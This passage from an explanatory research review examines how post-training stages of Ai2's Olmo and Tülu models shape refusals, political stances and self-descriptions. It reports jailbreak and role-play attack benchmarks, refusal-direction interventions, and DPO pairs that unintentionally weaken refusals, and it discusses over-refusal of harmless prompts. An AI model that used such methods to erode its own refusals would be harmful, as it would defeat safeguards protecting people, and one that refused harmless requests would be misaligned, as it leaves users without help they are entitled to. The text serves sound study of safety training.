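| WildGuardTest (plain and disguised requests) | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
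| JailbreakTrigger (disguised requests) | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now (role-play attacks) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest (disguised, harmful and harmless) | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

The average falls after both later stages, yet the 8B model's XSTest score rises, from about 407 correct answers out of 450 after SFT to 416 after DPO and 420 after RLVR. The model refused less on most of the other tests, so it probably improved by answering harmless prompts that it had previously refused. Lambert and colleagues do not report the safe and unsafe prompts separately, so this is an inference. If it is right, part of the apparent loss of safety after SFT is a correction of over-refusal. The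 larger drops in score on disguised harmful requests are a real loss of safety.

Averages also hide differences between kinds of harm. On HarmBench, the 8B model refused 100 per cent of requests for misinformation after SFT, 85.2 per cent after DPO and 79.6 per cent after RLVR. Its refusal rate for requests about illegal activities rose over the same stages, from 96.2 to 98.1 and then 100 per cent.

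### A direction for refusal

Refusal rates describe what a model writes. Several researchers have also compared its internal activity at different checkpoints. While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In OLMo 2 1B, the list has 2,048 numbers. Researchers record the activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

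$$\rho = \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_h} h_i^{\text{harmful}} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{j=1}^{n_b} h_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

The activations are $h$, the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts are $n_h$ and $n_b$, and the refusal direction is $\rho$. If activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 3) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be (5, 2) − (1, 3) = (4, −1).

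The subtraction gives a direction for any two sets of prompts, but that direction affects refusal only if changing the activations along it changes the refusal rate. Even then, the direction may partly represent harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) argues that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

Labunets applied this method to five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, using 60 harmful prompts. In the base model, intervening on the direction had a negligible effect, though there were few refusals for it to affect. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. Intervening already had an effect in the SFT checkpoint, but the effect was substantially larger after DPO, after RLVR and in the final Instruct model. The direction itself changed little, and from SFT onwards it aligned closely with the direction in the final model.

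Labunets warns against concluding that SFT creates the direction and DPO makes the model rely on it more. The results fit that account, but the released checkpoints differ in training objective, data and optimisation history. The larger effect after DPO could come from the preference method, the particular prompts and answers, or just further training. The DPO checkpoint also refused about as often as the SFT one, so the change inside the model was not visible in its behaviour on these prompts.

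Labunets's other experiments help explain where the refusal direction comes from. Many refusals in safety data begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Training on these examples pushes the activations for many different prompts towards the same opening, and so in roughly the same direction. When Labunets calculated how a small training step on refusals would change the finished model's activations, the average change pointed partly along the refusal direction. For steps on compliant answers or random English words, the change pointed the opposite way. Labunets also trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. More varied openings spread the change over more directions and made refusals more robust to interference with any one of them.

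Du and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with two models trained from it, the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint and Meta's own Instruct model. The two trained models refused 99 and 98 per cent of harmful requests. The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity to the refusal directions in both trained models. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A direction for whether a statement is true, found by the same subtraction, was highly similar in all three models. Post-training had changed the model's representation of refusal but left its representation of truth mostly intact. The two trained models are separate branches, so differences between them do not show how training after SFT changes a single model.

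It is less clear how much the refusal direction changed. Adding the base model's direction to the activations of the SFT checkpoint raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 85 per cent. In Meta's Instruct model, it raised them only from 0 to 8 per cent. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to post-trained models, which the SFT figure only partly supports. In the 2024 research on base-model refusals, directions from chat models did work in base models. The two results are compatible if post-training builds on a representation the base model already has and adds something the base model lacks.

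A single direction may describe refusal less well in models that reason before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four such models and found that intervening on the direction affected refusals less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The models' written reasoning also influenced whether they refused. In models trained on another model's reasoning, small differences in the first sentence of their own reasoning could fully determine whether they refused, and these patterns carried over between models with the same teacher. Olmo 3 Think learned its safety answers from DeepSeek-R1, so it may have learned similar opening sentences, which anyone can search for in its SFT data.

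### How preference data raise or lower refusals

Whether DPO makes a model more or less likely to refuse depends on the preference pairs. Pairs that rank a refusal above a harmful answer train the model towards refusing, and pairs with the opposite ranking train it towards complying. In OLMo 2, mislabelled preference pairs weakened refusals.

The scoring scheme for Tülu 3 could favour compliance even if every rating was correct. Ai2 collected four answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. The answer with the highest average was chosen. Suppose a refusal gets 1 for helpfulness and instruction-following and 5 for honesty and truthfulness, an average of 3. A harmful but accurate answer could get 5 for everything and be chosen instead. GPT-4o may well have marked such answers down anyway,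 but the instructions gave it no direct reason to. This is a plausible cause of the fall in safety scores after DPO, but Lambert and colleagues do not add a harmlessness rating and repeat the stage to test it.

DPO can weaken refusal even when the chosen answers are refusals. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, which raises the probability of other answers. In this case, much of the lost probability went to answers that complied with the unsafe prompts.

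Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo 1B, an earlier Ai2 model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. The model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. Their shared features largely cancel out when training compares them, and the small remaining difference can happen to raise the probability of a word with the opposite meaning.

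They also devised a score to find the pairs most likely to cause this, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

$H_c$ is the sum of the model's internal lists of numbers as it produces each token of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ is the same for the rejected answer. The first term multiplies the two sums entry by entry and adds up the results, and the second does this for $H_c$ with itself. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. If $H_c$ is (3, 1) and $H_r$ is (3, 0), the score is 9 − 10 = −1. If $H_r$ is (0, 3), the score is 3 − 10 = −7. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term to the DPO objective.

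A developer who wants more polite refusals might train a model on pairs of a good refusal and a clumsy one. Both responses are refusals, but training on many such pairs could make the model comply more often. Pairing a refusal with a harmful answer is safer because the model can tell the two apart more easily.

The effect of DPO on refusals also depends on the starting checkpoint. Lu and colleagues made six versions of OLMo 2 1B that refused at similar rates after SFT but diverged under the same DPO recipe. We can therefore infer little about a model's refusals from the fact that it went through DPO unless we also know the preference pairs and the starting checkpoint.

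### Reinforcement learning without safety examples

Tülu 3's RLVR stage is a fairly clean test of training without safety examples. Half of its 29,946 prompts were maths problems, and the other half were instructions with constraints that a program could check. The average safety score fell by 1.7 points in the 8B model and 0.7 in the 70B model, and rose by 1.2 in the 405B model. The largest change on any one test was in the 8B model, whose score on 300 role-play attacks fell from 69.7 to 62.0 per cent. If the two results were independent samples, the 95 per cent interval for that fall would run from almost zero to about 15 points. RLVR seems to have had little overall effect on refusals, though it may have weakened them somewhat under attack in the smallest model.

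Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, offer a theoretical reason to expect this. They treat an answer as following one of several paths, and show that ideal training changes the path probabilities like this:

$$p^{*}(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\,\exp\big(g_x(r)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of path $r$ before training, $g_x(r)$ is its chance of earning the reward on prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add to one. The strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model is $\beta$. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9. If neither refusing nor complying can earn a reward, both get the same factor and the probability stays at 0.9. If complying always earned the reward and refusing never did, the probability of refusing would fall to about 0.77 with $\beta$ at 1.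 More generally, safety stays the same when an answer's chance of success is statistically independent of whether it is safe.

However, the formula describes the best solution only for prompts in the training data. Tülu 3's RLVR data contained no dedicated safety prompts, so any change in refusals had to come from training on maths and formatting, through the weights that all prompts share. The formula doesn't account for this effect, and it assumes the drift penalty, which Ai2 dropped for Olmo 3.

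Cho and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used five sets of harmful prompts to test Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters after RLVR on maths or code, and found that safety stayed the same or improved. They measured how harmful the answers were, not how often the models refused, so a model that stopped refusing and gave useless answers would look just as safe.

RLVR may have a stronger effect on a different kind of refusal, declining to answer for lack of knowledge. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the rate of these refusals often collapses after RLVR, and models give confident answers instead. RLVR rewards a guess at a maths problem if it happens to be right, but never rewards "I don't know". A study that counted both kinds together could report that RLVR had weakened refusals even if the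 model declined harmful requests as often as before.

The method's reward can account for safety. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), a verifier checks whether each answer is safe and whether it is a refusal, and the model is rewarded only if the answer meets the safety and helpfulness criteria for that prompt. This trains refusal behaviour directly, and it can penalise over-refusal as well as harmful compliance.

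## Where political and moral stances come from

Opinions on immigration or abortion mostly enter a model through data that developers collected for other reasons, so it is harder to guess which stage they come from than it is for refusals, which developers put into safety data on purpose. Two studies seem to conflict on this. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO, rarely changes them afterwards. But *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found that the Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way on political questions as the checkpoints trained from it.

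### How SFT data changed answers on immigration

Bhatia and colleagues trained their own models, so they knew exactly what had changed between checkpoints. They started from four base models, Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen 3 (4B and 8B), and ran SFT on one of two public datasets. WildChat supplied 255,751 English examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5. Alpaca supplied 46,801 short tasks, written and answered by an older OpenAI model.

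The test questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues removed the purely factual ones and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion, religion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers used the probability it gave to each label. Averaging these probabilities gives what they call the model's value on a topic:

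$$V_s = \frac{1}{250}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p(s \mid y_{k,i})$$

Here $y_{k,i}$ is the model's $i$-th answer to the $k$-th of the topic's 50 questions, and $p(s \mid y_{k,i})$ is the judge's probability that this answer takes stance $s$. Each topic gets three numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.3 for support, 0.6 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose.

Two further measures describe how these numbers change between a checkpoint $t$ and a later one $t'$:

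$$M_s = V_s(t') - V_s(t), \qquad \eta_s = \frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}$$

The drift magnitude $M_s$ is the stage difference for one stance. The drift time $\eta_s$ is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before the stance comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.1 means nearly all the change happened in the first tenth of the stage.

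The judge seems reliable enough for these comparisons. Its labels matched human judgement for 92 of 100 sampled answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label in 93 per cent of 25,000 cases.

On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. SFT on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised support by 0.15, so opposition must have fallen by about 0.16. The base model and the questions were the same, so the SFT run caused the difference. WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca, but size alone would not explain why WildChat moved the answers toward neutrality and Alpaca moved them toward support.

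The content of the datasets explains the models' stances on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues looked for training examples similar to their test questions and had GPT-4o label the stance of those too. Of the similar examples, 72.3 per cent in WildChat were neutral, while 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. Alpaca's support for immigration may be part of a general tendency for model-written answers to agree with whatever a question proposes.

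These results show that SFT can quickly change the stances a model expresses, but not that the base model had none. Bhatia and colleagues say they left the study of pretraining for later work.

### The value gap in preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used sets of preference pairs. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SimPO. PPO first trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't use a frozen copy of the model, and its training signal fades once the chosen answer is ahead by a fixed margin.

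They describe the resulting drift as minimal or absent, which is fair only for some topics. With UltraFeedback, the neutral share on abortion fell by 0.05 under PPO, 0.10 under SimPO and 0.13 under DPO. But on climate change, PPO raised support by 0.20 and SimPO by 0.27. Both increases are larger than the rise in support for immigration that they attribute to SFT on Alpaca.

Their explanation for the small changes is that preference data usually have a low "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same stance. They measured the gap as the distance between the judge's probabilities for the two answers:

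$$g = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\big(p(s \mid y_c) - p(s \mid y_r)\big)^2}$$

If both answers are certainly neutral, $g$ is 0. If the chosen answer $y_c$ certainly supports immigration and the rejected answer $y_r$ certainly opposes it, $g$ is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets had a $g$ close to zero and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Such pairs can teach a model to be wordier but contain little information about immigration.

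To test this, Bhatia and colleagues made pairs with a large gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had Qwen 2.5 72B write one supporting and one opposing answer to each. In one run they always labeled the supporting answer as chosen, and in the other they swapped the labels. The table gives the effect of DPO on two models trained with SFT on WildChat. The averages are calculated from their per-topic results.

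| Topic | Llama 3 3B: rise in support when support is chosen | Llama 3 3B: rise in opposition when opposition is chosen | Qwen 3 4B: rise in support when support is chosen | Qwen 3 4B: rise in opposition when opposition is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Abortion | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Climate change action | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Death penalty | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
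| Average of 11 topics | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

DPO can therefore change a model's stances a great deal when the chosen and rejected responses take different stances. Bhatia and colleagues say it amplifies stances the SFT model already favours and moves the model only partway towards others. Qwen 3 4B fits this fairly well, but Llama 3 3B doesn't, since on average it moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. This may be partly because a model that already supports something has less room to support it more.

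PPO and SimPO had less effect than DPO. On immigration, with the supporting answers as the preferred ones, PPO left Llama 3 3B's support unchanged and SimPO raised it by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's drift penalty and SimPO's fixed margin. But they ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as for the other two, which could account for much of the difference. Their experiments with different penalties and margins don't rule this out. PPO had a larger effect in another of their models, where it raised opposition to climate action by 0.42.

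It is unclear whether Ai2's own pairs for Olmo 3 have a value gap. Many of them compare an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a much smaller Qwen model, which suggests that the answers differ more in quality than in opinion. The pairs are public, so anyone could run the same measurement on them.

### Left- and right-leaning text in the training data

Ceron and colleagues started from the training data instead. They studied Olmo 3 7B and two models from other developers, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, because the three share almost no pretraining data. They drew random samples of 200,000 to 500,000 documents from each pretraining and SFT dataset and used the whole DPO mixture. They excluded maths and code subsets of the pretraining data and all non-English text.

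Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, the document received that label. If one model chose left and the other chose right, the document received Gemma's label.

| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning (per cent) | Right-leaning (per cent) | Left-to-right ratio |
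|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 mid-training | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Olmo 3 SFT | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | Olmo 3 DPO | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining data, but their political text is more one-sided. The classifier's errors probably don't explain the imbalance. On news articles with human labels, it found 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones and 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, so it is more likely to have understated the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text than to have overstated it.

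A further check is less convincing. Among documents from 94 well-known American news outlets, 80 to 86 per cent came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79 per cent) count as left-leaning, so the share could be similar even if every outlet supplied the same number of documents.

A left-leaning document need not say anything about a particular policy, so Ceron and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini label stances on eight issues. The score for each issue in a dataset is

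$$S_{\text{pol}} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ and $O$ are the numbers of documents that support and oppose the policy. Neutral documents drop out. In their sample of the pretraining data for OLMo 2, which showed much the same patterns as Olmo 3, 413 documents supported restricting migration and 588 opposed it. The score is (413 − 588) / 1,001, or −0.17. In the SFT sample the counts were 17 and 87, a score of −0.67. Both datasets are against restrictions, the SFT data much more heavily, though this second score rests on only 104 documents out of more than 190,000.

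To measure the models' own stances, they used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, for instance that childcare should be free three days a week. Each statement had six wordings, including a negated and a reversed one, so that a model which agreed with everything would not seem to have an opinion. With 12 different instructions and 30 repetitions, this came to 2,160 answers per statement. The model's stance on a policy $p$ is an average over the set $\mathcal{J}_p$ of relevant statements:

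$$\text{Stance}_{p,m} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{J}_p|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{J}_p} a_{p,j}\, r_{m,j}$$

Here $r_{m,j}$ is model $m$'s response to statement $j$, from −1 for disagreement to 1 for agreement. The factor $a_{p,j}$ is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if agreeing means opposing the policy.

All the Olmo 3 checkpoints leaned the same way on each issue. They favoured social welfare, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society. They opposed free-market economics, restrictions on migration and cuts to public spending, and took almost no stance on law and order. The base model's answers were the least consistent, and on two of the eight issues its stance was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that the stances existed before post-training is therefore firm on six issues.

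### What the correlations can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the models' stances with those in their training data. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. For Olmo 3, the base model's correlation was 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3. The correlation was 0.96 for SFT and 0.93 for DPO. They conclude that models' stances closely reflect their training data, but note that correlation does not establish causation.

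The figures are high, but they say little about whether a model learned its stances from its own corpus in particular. The four pretraining corpora have very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model that matches one of them must therefore also match the others. If $M$ is the Olmo 3 base model, $D$ is Dolma 3 and $P$ is the Pile, the correlation between $M$ and $P$ cannot be lower than

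$$r_{MD}\,r_{DP} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{MD}^2)(1 - r_{DP}^2)}$$

With $r_{MD}$ at 0.92 and $r_{DP}$ at 0.953, the product is 0.877 and the square root is 0.119, so the minimum is 0.76 and the middle of the possible range is 0.88. Falcon 2's correlation with its own pretraining corpus is also 0.88, so Olmo 3 probably matches a corpus outside its training data about as well as Falcon 2 matches its own.

With only eight issues, the correlations are also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation between the base model and Dolma 3 runs from 0.62 to 0.99, so the rise from 0.91 to 0.96 after SFT could easily be chance. The eight issues also aren't really separate pieces of evidence. Support is the left-wing position on four of them and the right-wing position on the other four, so any moderately left-wing model or corpus will score above zero on the first group and below zero on the second.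 That alone produces a high correlation, even if the model has learned nothing about the individual issues.

The correlation for DPO is especially hard to interpret because Ceron and colleagues calculated one stance score for the whole mixture. If both answers in every pair favoured more welfare spending, the mixture would have a strong stance, but the model would learn almost nothing from it during DPO. The SFT comparison is also incomplete because Ai2 trained the Instruct SFT model from the Think SFT checkpoint, and Ceron and colleagues analysed only the Instruct mixture.

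A better test would compare models on the issues where their corpora differ, which could show more than another high correlation. The Pile and RefinedWeb differ significantly from Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 in how strongly they oppose free-market economics and favour an open foreign policy. If models learn stances from their own corpora, Pythia and Falcon 2 should differ from Olmo 3 in the same ways. The one clear deviation that Ceron and colleagues mention goes against this explanation, since Pythia slightly favours restricting migration while the Pile opposes it. This is weak evidence, however, because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

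### Direction and frequency

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Bhatia and colleagues let the model write freely and count neutral answers. Ceron and colleagues ask it to agree or disagree, which leaves little room for neutrality. If a model's shares of supporting and opposing answers are $s$ and $o$, we can separate how often it takes a side from which side it takes:

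$$q = s + o, \qquad d = \frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

Suppose that a base model's answers on immigration are 45 per cent supportive, 40 per cent neutral and 15 per cent opposed. The share of answers that take a side, $q$, is 0.6, and the net support among those answers, $d$, is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5. After SFT, the shares are 15, 80 and 5 per cent, so $q$ falls to 0.2 but $d$ is still 0.5. Bhatia and colleagues would correctly report a large drift towards neutrality, and Ceron and colleagues might, also correctly, find no change of direction.

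This explains the WildChat result but not the Alpaca one. SFT on Alpaca barely changed how often Llama 3 3B was neutral on immigration, but it moved about 0.15 of the total from opposition to support. The synthetic DPO pairs also changed the direction of answers. Post-training can evidently overturn a base model's lean.

It may have had no occasion to do so in Olmo 3. The pretraining, SFT and DPO data all lean the same way on all eight issues, so the direction would stay the same whether the model inherited it from pretraining or learned it again at each stage. Distinguishing these explanations would require SFT on data that lean the other way, or a comparison of several training orders, as in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026).

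Olmo 3's more trivial preferences show a similar pattern. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked four checkpoints of the 7B model for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, and then asked for the same choices in 30 everyday settings, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Strong preferences that held across settings were about as common in the base model (9.8 per cent of prompts) as after reinforcement learning (12.6 per cent), but strong preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent. The more firmly the SFT model held to an answer across settings, the more likely it was to share the base model's favourite. These choices are not much like moral stances such as opposing the death penalty, but here too post-training made the model repeat itself far more while adding few preferences that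 held across settings.

### Evidence for inherited and added leanings

A more direct way to test for inheritance is to give different base models the same later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) did this with reward models, which are language models that developers retrain to score answers. The same developer had trained two reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love".

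In their own training runs with about 77,000 pairs, the difference narrowed early on and then persisted. Roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma but did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. These runs started from chat versions of the models, so earlier post-training could have contributed. However, Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the pretrained versions. This is better evidence of inheritance than Ceron and colleagues' correlations, though it concerns single words and broad values rather than policies.

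Some leanings seem to appear only after pretraining. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven pairs of base and chat models short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They scored the answers in log-odds, where 0 is neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B went from −0.15 on China before post-training to +2.91 afterward, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven pairs shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable.

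Six out of seven could still be chance (the two-sided probability is 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. Bladon and Bent also accept that the base models may have had leanings that a forced choice didn't reveal. But the Qwen result is hard to dismiss, because the same test found no preference in the base model and a very strong one in the chat model. It also makes Ai2's decision to filter "Chinese political values" out of Olmo 3's reasoning data look sensible. Alibaba has not published its post-training data, so nobody outside the company can trace the preference further.

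Pretraining may matter even here, since all seven base models became somewhat more favourable to China when Bladon and Bent asked the questions in Chinese. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in commercial models, which were more positive about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They link this to government control of the media, which affects the Chinese text available for training.

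### Learned neutrality

A model has to learn to set out both sides of a question instead of taking one, and base models don't usually do it unprompted. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences. The base model's political leaning varied with the sentence. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but described access to abortion as a right. The Instruct model answered every political prompt neutrally, giving several sides.

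Tam argues that this explains why other researchers find chatbots left-leaning. A political quiz that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" rules out the even-handed answers the model usually gives, and the side it picks may be a poor guide to what it would write without that restriction. If so, the direction that Ceron and colleagues measured in Olmo 3's later checkpoints could be real but rarely appear in conversation.

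The model retained information about partisanship after becoming neutral. Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to identify a direction in the Instruct model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. On the 84 prompts, the base model's activations spanned 1.75 units along this direction, while the Instruct model's spanned only 0.40. When Tam added patterns associated with partisan rhetoric to both models' activations, the base model's text became partisan but the Instruct model's stayed balanced.

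Tam concludes that training cuts the connection between partisan knowledge and output. "Weakens" would be more accurate, because in earlier experiments Tam made the same Instruct model reverse its stances by pushing its activations along the whole direction. The comparison also covers only one model. Because Meta alternated SFT and DPO over several rounds, the comparison cannot show which of them produced the neutrality.

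Bhatia and colleagues' WildChat runs show that SFT alone is enough. But their neutral label includes refusals. Of the 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined, 62 per cent were refusal-style and only 38 per cent were balanced discussions. The rise of 0.38 in neutral answers may therefore include many that don't discuss immigration. The mix may well differ in Olmo 3 Instruct, for which Ai2 replaced older GPT-3.5 answers with new ones by GPT-4.1.

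Preference pairs can also teach neutrality if one answer is more neutral than the other. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained with DPO never to endorse or criticise what a user had done. A model judge selected the neutral answers for training from a set of candidates, half of which were generated with an explicit instruction to be neutral. The trained model's answers were neutral 45 per cent of the time on one test set and 96 per cent on another. The paper reports that the model also behaved in other, "extremely undesirable" ways, which it attributes to training the model never to take a stance.

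Whether an answer is neutral also depends on the request. Under the guidelines in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a chatbot is neutral if it writes a persuasive speech for either side on request, but not if it refuses to argue the requested side. A question with a false premise calls for a correction, and a question about what society should do calls for a balanced account. By these guidelines, a judge that only labels stances would wrongly count the speech as partisan and the refusal as neutral.

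DPO can also quickly remove the neutrality that a model learns in SFT. After SFT on WildChat, Llama 3 3B answered most questions about abortion neutrally. DPO then used fewer than 10,000 of Bhatia and colleagues' one-sided pairs, spread over all 11 topics. This cut the share of neutral answers about abortion by 0.86 when the chosen answers supported abortion and by 0.85 when they opposed it.

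## Where claims and denials of inner life come from

A chatbot that answers a political question with "I have no personal opinions" also makes a claim about itself. Chatbots usually deny having feelings or being conscious, but the same model may claim both when a user words the question differently. In the most complete trace so far, Šekrst followed such statements in OLMo 2 1B from the training data to the model's answers.

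### Forty test items at 35 checkpoints

Šekrst chose 40 test items before the main runs and did not change them afterwards. Twelve are unfinished sentences, such as "As an AI language model, I don't have", for which the test compares the probabilities of several possible next words. Ten are claims about the model, including "I am conscious" and "I am in pain right now". Another ten compare the probabilities of matched sentences, and the last eight are chat prompts.

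Each of the ten claims comes in five framings: the plain question, a story in which a chatbot is asked the question, a quoted claim whose source the model has to name, a report that someone asked a model the question, and the question preceded by a statement that the model has no inner life. Each checkpoint answered every combination of claim and framing 25 times, and a keyword program sorted the resulting 1,250 answers into assertions, denials, hedges, deflections and other replies.

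Two of the ten claims are controls: that the model remembers earlier conversations and that it consists of parameters. An answer can therefore count as an assertion without claiming consciousness, as "Yes, I am made of parameters" does.

Šekrst tested 32 base checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, along with its checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. The final model had also gone through RLVR, so comparing it with the SFT checkpoint measures the combined effect of DPO and RLVR. For contrast, Šekrst also tested 34 checkpoints of Pythia 410M, an older model from EleutherAI. Its training corpus, the Pile, dates from before chatbot transcripts were common on the web.

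### Set phrases in four corpora

Šekrst also counted set phrases in the Pile, Ai2's Dolma v1.7 web corpus, the Tülu 3 SFT mixture and OLMo 2's preference pairs. The table gives rounded occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | SFT mixture | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
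| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "As an AI language model" appears 1,737 times in the SFT mixture and 742 times in Dolma. Dolma is far larger, at 2.6 trillion tokens, so the phrase is more than 9,000 times as frequent per token in the SFT mixture. Even in the SFT mixture, at most one example in 540 contains it.

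Ai2 chose the mixture as a whole but probably didn't choose this phrase, although Šekrst argues that every sentence in a curated mixture reflects a decision. The mixture contains far more WildChat conversations with answers by GPT-4 than hardcoded Ai2 prompts about the model. Much of the stock wording may have come from those answers, in which case OLMo 2 learned to describe itself partly from OpenAI's model.

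The count used Dolma v1.7 as a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text. Ai2 has published the actual mixtures, so anyone could repeat the count on them. The figures for preference pairs include both chosen and rejected answers, so they cannot show whether DPO made the model more likely to use the phrase.

Web text also contains descriptions of chatbots talking. Expressions such as "the chatbot replied" and "the AI responded" occur 1,415 times in Dolma and once in the two post-training mixtures. At Dolma's rate, we would expect about 0.6 occurrences in mixtures that small, so these counts don't show a difference between web text and post-training data. The two do differ in first-person phrases, which are rare in web text and common in post-training data.

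### From a character to the default speaker

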